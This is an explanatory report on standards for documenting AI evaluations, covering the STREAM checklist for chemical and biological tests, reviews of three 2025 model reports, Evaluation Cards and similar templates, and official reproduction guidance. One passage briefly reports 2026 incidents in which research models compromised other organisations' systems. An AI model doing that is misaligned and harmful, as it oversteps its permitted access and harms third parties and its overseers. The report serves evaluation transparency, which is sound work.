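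Making chemical or biological weapons takes specialist knowledge and laboratory skill that few people have. Developers test whether a model could coach a novice through the difficult steps, which would let more people make the weapons. Many leading AI companies have committed to regular testing, and they use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. A reader who doesn't know how a developer ran a test can't judge whether those safeguards are too weak or needlessly strict.

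*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a report should contain so that outsiders can judge a chemical or biological evaluation of an AI model. The name stands for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. Its eight authors include staff of METR, Stanford University, the AI governance institute GovAI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds and runs tests of AI models. They started from a checklist one of them had written in 2024 and revised their drafts after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version appeared in August 2025.

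### The criteria

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all of them. For example, a test graded by people requires different details from one graded by a model, and a multiple-choice test requires neither set.

| Group | Reader's question | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | What danger does the test relate to? | The capability and the threat; which scores would be strong evidence for or against the capability; a sample item with an answer |
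| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Is the test sound, and are the grades right? | Number of items; answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key; for free-text answers, who or what graded them, how, and with what agreement |
| Model elicitation (3) | Did the testers see the most the model can do? | Model version; active safeguards and attempts to get around them; prompts, tools and limits |
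| Model performance (3) | How well did the model do, and how certain is the score? | Mean, maximum or other suitable statistics; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance (5) | Is that score high or low? | Number and expertise of the people who took the test, their scores and their working conditions; or the reason nobody took it, and another comparison |
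| Results interpretation (5) | Does the conclusion follow? | The risk conclusion and its evidence; results that would have changed it; a forecast; time staff had to consider the results; disagreements |

The criterion on strong evidence is useful because many scores are inconclusive. In a hypothetical example from the standard, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, because science undergraduates reach 60% and real laboratory work is harder. A score of 60% or more would only be a reason to test further. Readers also need to know whether the developer chose the 60% threshold before or after seeing the results.

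The criteria for automated graders address the same topics as the documentation of jailbreak judges, but in less detail. Developers should name the grading model, describe its instructions and report at least one statistic on how well it agreed with human experts or another automated grader. In the standard's example, three experts regrade a random 192 of 1,920 answers, and the rank correlation with the automated grades is about 0.8. Readers could not use this figure to correct the model's score, because the correlation would be the same if the grader scored every answer too high by the same number of points. The average error in points would also be useful.

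Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. In another invented example, the same model averages 47.3% with standard settings and 52.6% with additional scaffolding, the software that helps a model work through a task. It averages 63.7% when it also has a larger budget and the testers keep the best of five attempts. If the 60% threshold from the troubleshooting example applied here, the developer could rule out the capability under the first two setups but not the third. A report that gave only the first score, though accurate, would mislead readers about what the model can do.

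The last group covers how developers get from scores to a decision. Developers should state what evidence would have led them to a different conclusion. In the standard's example, a developer lists five possible findings, such as the model scoring above the average expert on at least two benchmarks, and will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of them occur. The developer gives the list to government institutes before testing, which makes it harder to change the threshold afterwards. Developers should also report how long staff had to consider the results, because some past releases allowed only hours or days.

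### Minimum and full compliance

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further details for full credit. A report scores 1 for the minimum plus all or most of the further details, 0.5 for the minimum alone and 0 for less than that. A report that includes the further details but omits part of the minimum normally scores 0.

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges, the reasons for them and whether the developer set them in advance |
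| Check of the automated grader | Whether anyone compared it with people or another grader | A measure of agreement and the share of answers compared, or a reason for not checking |
| Elicitation | A list of methods, including prompts, sampling and tools | Detailed descriptions, time or token limits and settings such as temperature |
| Time to consider results | Any statement about it | A rough number of days |

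McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. They award half points to recognise good-faith efforts.

A passage from OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows how the scoring works. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) discuss it as a case where a small omission changed the meaning of a result. OpenAI used an early variant of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. It said it used the "single select multiple choice" condition and reported a score of 59% for both o3 and the earlier model o1.

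The passage meets the minimum for the answer-format criterion because OpenAI named the format and said which variant it used. For full credit, developers must also flag scoring details that readers would not expect and that could affect the results, and must acknowledge and justify any departure from the method the test's designers recommend. The passage doesn't mention that SecureBio recommends a much harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, so on a strict reading of the rule it earns 0.5. A lenient grader could object that SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had no published method to depart from.

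OpenAI would probably have earned the full point by adding one sentence explaining that choosing one answer is easier than finding all the correct ones, so the test might no longer distinguish between strong models. When SecureBio later ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, whereas a reader of the original report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of virology.

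### Three reports compared with the standard

Reed and colleagues published their comparison in October 2025. It covers the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. Two analysts independently graded most of the evaluations, but only one initially assessed the Gemini report. All three researchers then discussed every grade, settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote, and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

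They counted how many applicable criteria each evaluation at least partially met. For o3, ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, met 11 of 20, and a set of long-form questions about biological risk met 8 of 22. No evaluation in the Claude report exceeded 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report exceeded 5 of 19.

Developers could improve their reports considerably by copying one another, because the reports had different strengths. For the virology test, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. OpenAI explained clearly that it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks. A report that combined the best practices from all of them would at least partially meet 16 of 23 criteria and fully meet eight of them (counting alternatives, such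 as human and automated grading, once).

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. The missing information included sample test questions, full details of elicitation and specific conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for example, described a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" without quoting any of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. The number of questions was more informative because it let readers estimate a score's uncertainty, which is about 17 percentage points either way for a score near 50%.

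The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so it showed steady improvement but not how capable the model was. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. However, they disclose that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. This mismatch supports STREAM's strict rule that information counts only if it appears in the model report itself. The developer knows which version of a test it ran, but readers who look up a baseline elsewhere can easily pick one from a different version.

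The scores are a reasonable guide to what was missing from these reports but a poor guide to the industry, because Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, and some companies published none for their flagship models. All three researchers helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people could reasonably grade some passages differently. They don't give an agreement rate for their two analysts, which STREAM requires when people grade a model's answers.

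### Reporting since the study

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no second version of STREAM, no published scores for newer reports and no developer that publicly says it follows the standard. The 2025 scores may well be out of date, since Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

Some later documents contain the kind of detail STREAM calls for. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio states in two sentences that it tested two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026 with biological content filtering switched off. This is weak evidence that the standard has spread, because SecureBio staff helped write STREAM.

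Safeguards also change after a report comes out. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of a benchmark with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most models' scores barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. STREAM has no criterion for updating a report, so a fully compliant report could describe safeguards that users no longer encounter. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes reporting how well safeguards work on shared benchmarks, including their false positive rates. STREAM mainly covers which safeguards were on during a test and how hard the testers tried to get around them.

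### Compliance with a flawed test

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM assesses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. A report can comply even if the evaluation or the developer's risk assessment is badly flawed, as long as it gives outsiders the information they need to notice the flaws. The researchers also warn against using a STREAM score to judge whether a model is safe.

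Under several STREAM criteria, a developer can get full credit for explaining why it did not validate its automated grader, test the model under other conditions or recruit people for a baseline. For example, a developer could write 40 questions, have an unvalidated model grade the answers, and say that it had no time for a human baseline or further tests. If the rest of the report is complete, it could score close to full marks even though the test shows very little.

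This is defensible for a reporting standard. A reader who knows that nobody checked the grader can discount the result, and a rule that rewarded only completed checks would encourage developers to run token ones. But a high STREAM score could easily look like approval of the test, especially in a coloured chart that compares companies, so anyone who publishes scores should assess the test separately. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading a safety evaluation as a scientific experiment by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. STREAM helps most with the first question. It also makes developers show their reasoning on the second, but readers still have to judge that reasoning.

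The standard's restriction to benchmarks matters more as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models scored almost perfectly on most public multiple-choice benchmarks in this field and clearly outperformed human experts. The virology test was an exception at the time, but SecureBio reports that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on SecureBio's static tests, which measure knowledge. A developer can't use a test to rule out danger once its model beats the experts, but a high score also doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

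Human uplift studies address that question more directly. Participants attempt a difficult task, such as a laboratory procedure, with or without AI help, and researchers compare the results. STREAM's first version does not fully cover these studies or red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangerous behaviour. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Readers of these studies need details that a benchmark checklist does not cover. These include how long participants had, because help that makes little difference in two days might make a large one over several months. Readers also need to know which harmless substance or organism stood in for the dangerous one, and how similar the work was.

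### Details that could help an attacker

Some details of chemical and biological evaluations are too dangerous to publish. STREAM's examples of hazardous information include detailed instructions for acquiring weapons, help with critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. Descriptions of how testers got around a model's safeguards could help people do the same. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) adds attention hazards, meaning that a report can increase risk simply by making more people aware of how they might misuse AI. It also acknowledges that more detail makes results more credible and easier to replicate.

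STREAM gives developers two ways to withhold such details without losing credit. They can redact part of a sample question if readers can still see how complex the task is. The standard's example blacks out the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see how long the missing passages are and learn that the question is slightly harder than the median. Developers can also give details that redaction can't protect to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and say so in the report. That party must then supply an attestation, a statement about the withheld information.

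Developers decide for themselves what is too sensitive to publish, and the standard also protects proprietary methods. A company could therefore withhold a prompting technique for commercial reasons and describe it as a security risk. But much of the standard covers details that would not help an attacker, such as the number of questions, the agreement between graders, the confidence interval and the days allowed for review. Secrecy might explain why the 2025 reports lack sample questions and elicitation details. It is a much weaker excuse for omitting the conditions that would have changed a conclusion, particularly as Anthropic had published benchmark thresholds. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers who weigh evidence as a whole omit these conditions because they are hard to state in advance, and recommend publishing indicative conditions that the developer can later revise.

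Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured claims about loss of control over AI that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, so an auditor has little to check. Chemical and biological testing is further along, since it at least has benchmarks and expert scores, but an attestation would be just as uninformative there if the developer's claim were too vague to test.

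### Whether attestation is an adequate substitute

Attestation works well for facts that one qualified person can check. For example, a government biologist can read a whole private test and confirm that the redacted sample is typical, and the public loses little by not seeing the rest. Attestation works less well for matters of judgement, such as whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, because only the few people the developer has admitted can look for faults. Publication would let any expert do so.

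*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5, and it says its agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks, gave less conclusive results than its knowledge tests.

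Even STREAM's own example text shows how heavily readers may have to rely on an attestation. A fictional developer lists "unreported internal testing" of 12 threat scenarios as important evidence for its risk rating. Six government experts reviewed the method and confirmed the rating, but the text doesn't describe the scenarios, how long the experts spent on them or how the model performed, so outsiders could not tell if the experts were wrong.

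Attesters also cannot easily detect when a developer shows them selected material. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, as a warning about companies' safety evidence. A dishonest company could still fill in the STREAM template. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz describes the same reliance on companies' honesty in the 2026 incidents in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta compromised other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed the incidents, but outsiders could not have discovered or verified them.

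Key AI companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful. Access produces usable evidence only if it matches the claim in the report. An evaluator who tests an early version with its filters on can't say what the released model would do for someone who bypasses them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model to test for misalignment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version misses incidents earlier in development, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. That argument mainly concerns models acting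 against their developers. Assessing weapons risk after release still requires testing the released version.

STREAM would be stronger if it specified what an attestation must contain. The attester should name the withheld details, the model version and the dates of access, and say what they checked and what they could not. They should also disclose who paid them and whether the developer could edit the statement. "We shared our methods with an independent institute" would then earn no credit. A more useful statement would report that two virologists read all 33 questions in three days, found four ambiguous and did not rerun the test. Those details would help readers judge the review without revealing any questions.

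Outside evaluators sometimes withhold information too. SecureBio does not give developers the solutions to its private tests and reports only overall results, so that companies can't optimise their models for particular questions. The developer then can't document the grading, and McCaslin and colleagues advise evaluators to fill in the parts of the report they know best. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to protect such secrets and build trust in proprietary benchmarks. Such a system might show that a particular test ran on a particular model, but people would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

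According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 2028. If the summaries include only a finding of compliance, readers will be no better able to judge a biological test than they are now.

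## Evaluation Cards and other templates for documenting benchmarks

STREAM covers developers' reports on their own chemical and biological tests. Scores on most other benchmarks are scattered across leaderboards, research papers and company announcements, often under inconsistent names and without the test settings. Since 2025, several groups have designed templates that put this information into a common form.

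The largest project is Evaluation Cards. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people working on AI evaluation, introduced it in June 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which software assembles the cards from existing records, so developers do not have to fill in a form. This saves work but makes blank fields harder to interpret.

### Building the schema

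Reuel and colleagues started with a systematic review. They kept 52 of 748 candidate papers, all published between 2020 and 2025 and proposing evaluation practices or reporting standards. Two reviewers independently extracted and classified 730 recommendations and agreed closely. The team sorted the recommendations into five groups, which were design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication.

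Many of the recommendations concern steps that don't appear in published documents, such as pilot runs. The team left these out of the working schema because someone would have had to enter the information by hand. The schema has 28 fields, including a benchmark's goal, scoring method, intended uses and limitations.

Interviews between February and April 2026 shaped how the cards present this information. (The paper reports 10 interviewees in some places and 12 in others; its table lists 12.) Technical evaluators wanted the exact settings, while policy staff had little time and wanted clear conclusions. The website therefore has a research view, which lists each missing setting, and a summary view, which has a plain-language note that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

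The data come mainly from Every Eval Ever and Auto-BenchmarkCards. Every Eval Ever is a shared repository of evaluation results in a common format. Testers contribute some of the results, and software collects others from leaderboards. Auto-BenchmarkCards uses a language model to write a description of each benchmark from its paper and online repositories, and checks the description against those sources.

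Each score also has a label with five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the label shows that the score is accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The label can also show whether a safety score covers a whole benchmark or only one category of risk.

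### The four signals

In June 2026 the collection covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results (101,843 in the paper's abstract, 101,955 in its main text). The software computes four signals from these records.

| Signal | How the software computes it | Result in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flags a result if its record lacks the temperature or the maximum output length; tests of agents also need the harness, evaluation plan and limits | 96.5% of 50,461 distinct results flagged |
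| Reporting completeness | Averages 28 fields for each benchmark; a field with half its parts filled in counts as 0.5 | Median of 10.7% |
| Provenance | Records whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and attaches risk categories to the benchmark | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark reported by one party only |
| Comparability | Flags scores for the same model and metric that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | 94 of 181 groups with scores from several organisations (51.9%) |

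Only 3.5% of results passed the reproducibility check, although it required just two settings for most tests. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both developers and outsiders, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

The coalition has since changed the check. EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items: decoding settings such as temperature, reasoning budget, output length, harness, harness version, handling of long contexts, test set and number of attempts. Any one of several fields can satisfy an item, and the software skips items that do not apply to a test. The live figures in EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* show that 78% of results now lack at least one item, so 22% have complete setup documentation by this definition. EvalEval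 Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* still puts complete documentation at about 3%. The increase may not reflect better reporting, because both the definition and the collection changed.

Neither version of the check includes the prompt or the judge. A jailbreak benchmark score could therefore pass without identifying the model that graded the answers, even though changing the judge can change how the tested models rank.

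### What the completeness score measures

The median completeness was 10.7%, or 3 of the 28 fields. This may be low because most benchmarks had no description from Auto-BenchmarkCards, rather than because benchmark documentation is thin, as Reuel and colleagues conclude. In their data, only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a description, so the median benchmark almost certainly lacked one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and those without one scored 11%.

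The median therefore mainly shows how many benchmarks the coalition's software had processed. A benchmark with an excellent paper would score about 11% if it had no generated description. No benchmark could score above 26 of 28, or 93%, because the fields for preregistration and maintenance status were empty for every benchmark.

The completeness score for a model is the average over the benchmarks that somebody has reported for it. This formula does not penalize a developer for publishing no safety results. The EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* nevertheless says that a low score may mean that whole categories, such as safety, are missing.

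### When two scores disagree

To compare scores, the software calculates

spread = (highest score − lowest score) / range of the metric

and flags any spread above 0.05. This can expose disagreements that are invisible on any single leaderboard. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, for instance, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

Some flags probably come from matching the wrong records. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names each for models, metrics and benchmarks. Their software had correctly identified 98.3% of the models, but only 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks.

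The fixed threshold works poorly for some safety results. If one laboratory measures an attack success rate of 1% and another measures 4%, the software doesn't flag the difference, although one rate is four times the other. On a 100-question benchmark where a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, two identical runs would differ by more than 5 points about 44% of the time. A rule based on the uncertainty of each score would handle both cases better, but testers would have to supply that uncertainty, which is optional in Every Eval Ever.

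Safety results come from outsiders more often than other kinds of results do. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of safety results, compared with 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks. But almost every pair of model and benchmark has results from only one party, so most safety scores probably depend on a single outside tester.

### Why the software leaves blanks

The EvalEval Coalition never fills a gap with an estimate. Its *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* states, "If a developer did not publish a score, the cell is empty." The coalition shows undisclosed fields beside disclosed ones on its site and treats a missing safety result as information in itself. Its *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* describes a company's safety score as "a claim, not an audited fact".

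This is a sensible rule. Suppose a tester ran a model at temperature 1 and did not record it. If the software filled in zero because many testers use zero, the score would wrongly appear comparable with scores from runs at temperature zero. Filling in a missing safety score with the average for similar models would be worse, because the developer of an unusually unsafe model could get an average score by publishing nothing.

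The coalition's interpretation of blank fields is less convincing. The *Quickstart* describes an undisclosed detail as a claim "deliberately not made", but a field can also be blank because the software failed to collect published information. In the June data, the evaluation plan and limits were missing from 100% of results for agents. Some testers, including METR, do describe their limits, so a field that is empty in every record probably reflects the collection process as much as the testers' disclosure. Separate codes for "not disclosed", "not collected" and "not applicable" would remove much of this ambiguity. The newer reproducibility check already treats "not applicable" separately.

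The cards also still contain some inference despite the rule. A language model writes the benchmark descriptions, and software matches different names that appear to refer to the same model. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, the summary view shows their median.

### Three templates for people to fill in

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation. Its template has six parts: who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. One useful entry describes what would make the results obsolete, such as further training of the model.

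*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary that developers publish wherever people download or use a model. It lists the languages and types of input tested, then capability and safety results, each with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. The paper's sample card for OLMo 2, a language model from Ai2, shows the format's limits. Its only safety score, 80.6, averages six datasets, because the developers had not published separate results. A reader can't tell whether the model did badly on any particular risk.

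*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) documents the evaluation method instead of the model. Its 27 questions cover an evaluation's origin, scope, data, procedure and reliability. Benchmark makers can answer them once, and any number of model cards can then refer to the answers. If a model grades the responses in an evaluation, the makers should name it and give its instructions, temperature and agreement with people or other judges. The sample factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, reports that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences 80% of the time. As with the HarmBench judge, an agreement rate doesn't show which kinds of error the judge makes.

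| Template | What it documents | Who fills it in | Mandatory fields | Error rates, thresholds or curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards (June 2026) | Scores, settings, benchmarks and their sources | Software, from published records and contributions | None; partly filled cards are acceptable | Optional field for a score's uncertainty; no field for thresholds or curves |
| Audit Cards (April 2025) | Auditors, access, payment, method and review | Auditors or report writers | None; "a flexible guide rather than a rigid requirement" | No dedicated entry; refers auditors to guidance for each type of test |
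| EvalCards (November 2025) | A model's capability and safety results | The model's developer, at release | Ability tested, benchmark, metric and prompting method; no required benchmarks | None |
| Eval Factsheets (December 2025) | The design of a benchmark or other evaluation | Its makers | Some, mainly those needed to reproduce results | Judge agreement and confidence intervals; no dedicated entry for thresholds or curves |

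None of the four templates has a dedicated field for a judge's recall and false positive rate at a stated threshold. Makers could put these figures in the general fields, but someone who hasn't measured a false positive rate gets no reminder to do so. Every Eval Ever can link to a file of results for individual test items, which could supply the scores and labels needed to plot a performance curve.

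### Whether people fill in templates

Model cards have the longest record. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 cards from the same site, but this is weak evidence of progress because the sample is much smaller. The cards in this later sample often mentioned limitations, bias and safety evaluation but rarely described them in depth, and about 40% named no out-of-scope uses.

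Longer reports have similar gaps. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each part of their template, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the auditors evaluated, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how the developer chose and paid the auditors. No report specified when its results would become obsolete. Four documents from Google DeepMind averaged between 0.56 and 1.44, so practice was inconsistent even within one company.

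Laws, standards and company policies did little to close these gaps. Of the 21 that Staufer and colleagues examined, 8 required or recommended disclosing how developers choose and pay auditors, and only 2 required or recommended disclosing auditors' access and resources.

One likely reason reports are incomplete is the effort of writing them. An expert interviewed for *Audit Cards* cited time constraints, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time from people who already have too little, especially in small organisations. Dhar and colleagues want a short card partly because they consider model cards slow to write. But readers then have to find the missing information themselves. To complete the OLMo 2 card, Dhar and colleagues had to search cited papers and benchmark websites for the metrics, even though OLMo's developers publish more than most.

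Automation removes much of this work. The Evaluation Cards software rebuilds the entire collection in under 20 minutes on an ordinary server. But it can only collect published information, so testers still have to record their settings when they run the test.

### Whether templates help readers

There is less evidence on this question. In *What's documented in AI?*, researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that adding the cards was moderately correlated with higher weekly downloads. This gives developers a reason to write cards, but it doesn't show that users chose more suitable models or avoided misusing them.

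Interviewees were generally positive about Evaluation Cards, and one head of policy said the tool saved a lot of time. But the researchers had built the tool they were showing and had recruited the interviewees through their own networks. Dhar and colleagues say they have not tested their card with users.

Researchers could easily test the cards directly by showing two groups of buyers the same benchmark scores, giving only one group the cards, and counting how many people in each group notice that two scores come from incompatible setups. They could also measure how long the buyers take, since even a complete card has no value if readers ignore it. Interviewees told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level.

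### Box-ticking and automatic checks

Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a rule by publishing something incomplete or selectively positive. Reuel and colleagues see the same danger in their own system, since a developer could present a high completeness score as proof of a good test. They try to prevent this by assigning no grades, pass marks or rankings.

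Every model's page nevertheless has a badge such as "36%, 14 / 39 reported", and the coalition's guide explains how developers can raise the percentage. Developers and journalists will probably treat it as a grade. The completeness formula also gives credit for any entry, so a limitations field containing "none known" would count as much as a list of measured failures.

The main reply to this objection is that programs can check structured records far more thoroughly than people can check reports. Software can find missing fields in 100,000 results, compare scores from different sources and use a checksum to detect whether a results file has changed. Simple rules can also catch mistakes that authors overlook. Bordes and colleagues classify ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images, as "Large" in their example factsheet, although their definitions put anything above a million samples in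 a higher category.

This reply works well for numbers and poorly for free text. A program can confirm that a record includes a temperature, but not that the tester used it or that a paragraph on limitations includes the most important one. Auto-BenchmarkCards already has this problem, because it checks descriptions for accuracy but not completeness. Templates would be harder to fill with empty statements if they required counts and item-level data wherever possible, and kept free text for matters that need explanation.

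### A sample card for a judge of medical advice

The invented card below applies this principle to a judge that decides whether a chatbot's medical advice is harmful. It gives counts next to percentages, so a program can check the arithmetic.

| Entry | Medical advice judge, version 1.2 |
|---|---|
| Maker and interests | A university hospital; a chatbot company paid for the labelling but could not edit the results |
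| Components | A downloadable language model with 8 billion parameters, trained further on labelled advice; instructions, version 3; a harness that passes on the question and the first 2,000 tokens of the answer |
| Score | The model's probability for "harmful", from 0 to 1 |
| Definition of harmful | Advice likely to cause injury or delay necessary care if the patient follows it |
| Intended use | Comparing chatbots on English questions from adults; selecting answers for clinicians to review |
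| Uses to avoid | Blocking answers without human review; grading a chatbot that already uses this judge as a filter |
| Test data | 3,400 answers from five chatbots, each to a different question; two clinicians labelled every answer without knowing its source, and a third settled disagreements |
| Thresholds | Fixed on separate data before the test |
| Known failures at 0.50 | Missed 24 of 50 wrong doses for children; flagged 21 of 100 correct answers about preventing overdoses |
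| Not tested | Other languages; conversations with several turns; answers written to deceive the judge |
| Reproduction | Model files, code and settings, with the score and labels for each test answer; up to five verdicts may change on a repeat run |
| Version history | 1.0 (March 2026): flagged 105 of 500 fixed control answers at 0.50. 1.1 (June): new instructions, flagged 80. 1.2 (October): longer answers accepted, flagged 81. All versions available until October 2027 |

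The results take up two more rows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Precision if 2% of answers are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 352 of 400, or 88% (84% to 91%) | 180 of 3,000, or 6.0% (5.2% to 6.9%) | 23% |
| 0.85 | 256 of 400, or 64% (59% to 69%) | 24 of 3,000, or 0.8% (0.5% to 1.2%) | 62% |

The entry on interests follows Audit Cards, and the entry on the judge's configuration follows Eval Factsheets. None of the four templates has a required field equivalent to the two operating points or the control answers. A program could recalculate the results from the file of scores and labels and warn users that version 1.1 flagged far fewer control answers than version 1.0, but it could not check whether the clinicians' labels were right or whether the hospital had left out a failure it knew about.

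A hospital that reviews flagged answers can use the card to choose a threshold. If 200 of every 10,000 answers are harmful, the lower threshold catches 176 of them and the higher one catches 128. The lower threshold also sends clinicians about 510 extra harmless answers, or roughly 11 for each additional harmful answer it catches.

A researcher who wants to estimate how often a chatbot gives harmful advice has a different use for the card. Suppose the judge flags 95 of 1,000 answers at 0.50 and 35 at 0.85. Without the card, the chatbot's harmful-advice rate could appear to be either 9.5% or 3.5%. Correcting each figure with the judge's error rates gives

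(0.095 − 0.060) / (0.88 − 0.060) = 4.3% and (0.035 − 0.008) / (0.64 − 0.008) = 4.3%.

The 95% confidence interval is about 1.8% to 6.7% at the lower threshold and 2.4% to 6.2% at the higher one. The higher threshold gives a more precise estimate, even though it misses more harmful answers, because it produces far fewer false alarms. The judge's error rates may differ on a new chatbot, so the researcher should also have clinicians label a sample of that chatbot's answers.

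## Reproduction procedures in NIST, international and EU guidance

A completed card describes how a tester obtained a score. Other people also need the test items, the code and the exact settings to reproduce the score. In 2026, several official bodies published advice on what evaluators should keep and share for this purpose. This advice mostly covers tests of what a model can do, with much less on tests of safeguards.

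### Four documents, one backed by law

NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) in January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary and sets a 31 March deadline for comments. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Its news list doesn't include one, and NAAIMES still cited the draft in its July guidance.

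That guidance builds on the NIST draft, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST (2026) likewise describes the network's earlier, preliminary consensus as reflecting many of NIST's own efforts. Agreement between the guidance and the draft is therefore not independent evidence that the advice is right.

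*What information should AI evaluators share?* is a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which is housed in the government department ISED. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out safety commitments for developers that sign it.

| Document | Status | Main subject | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | Voluntary | Choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks | Other kinds of evaluation, which NIST plans to cover separately |
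| NAAIMES's best practice | Voluntary | Running existing automated benchmarks | Safeguard tests, agents, models' tendencies, uplift studies, building a benchmark, interpreting results |
| ISED's post | Voluntary | What to publish and what to withhold | Transcripts, results for each item, records of tuning |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign, with a binding law behind it | Developers' duties for the most capable models | How close a repeat score must be |

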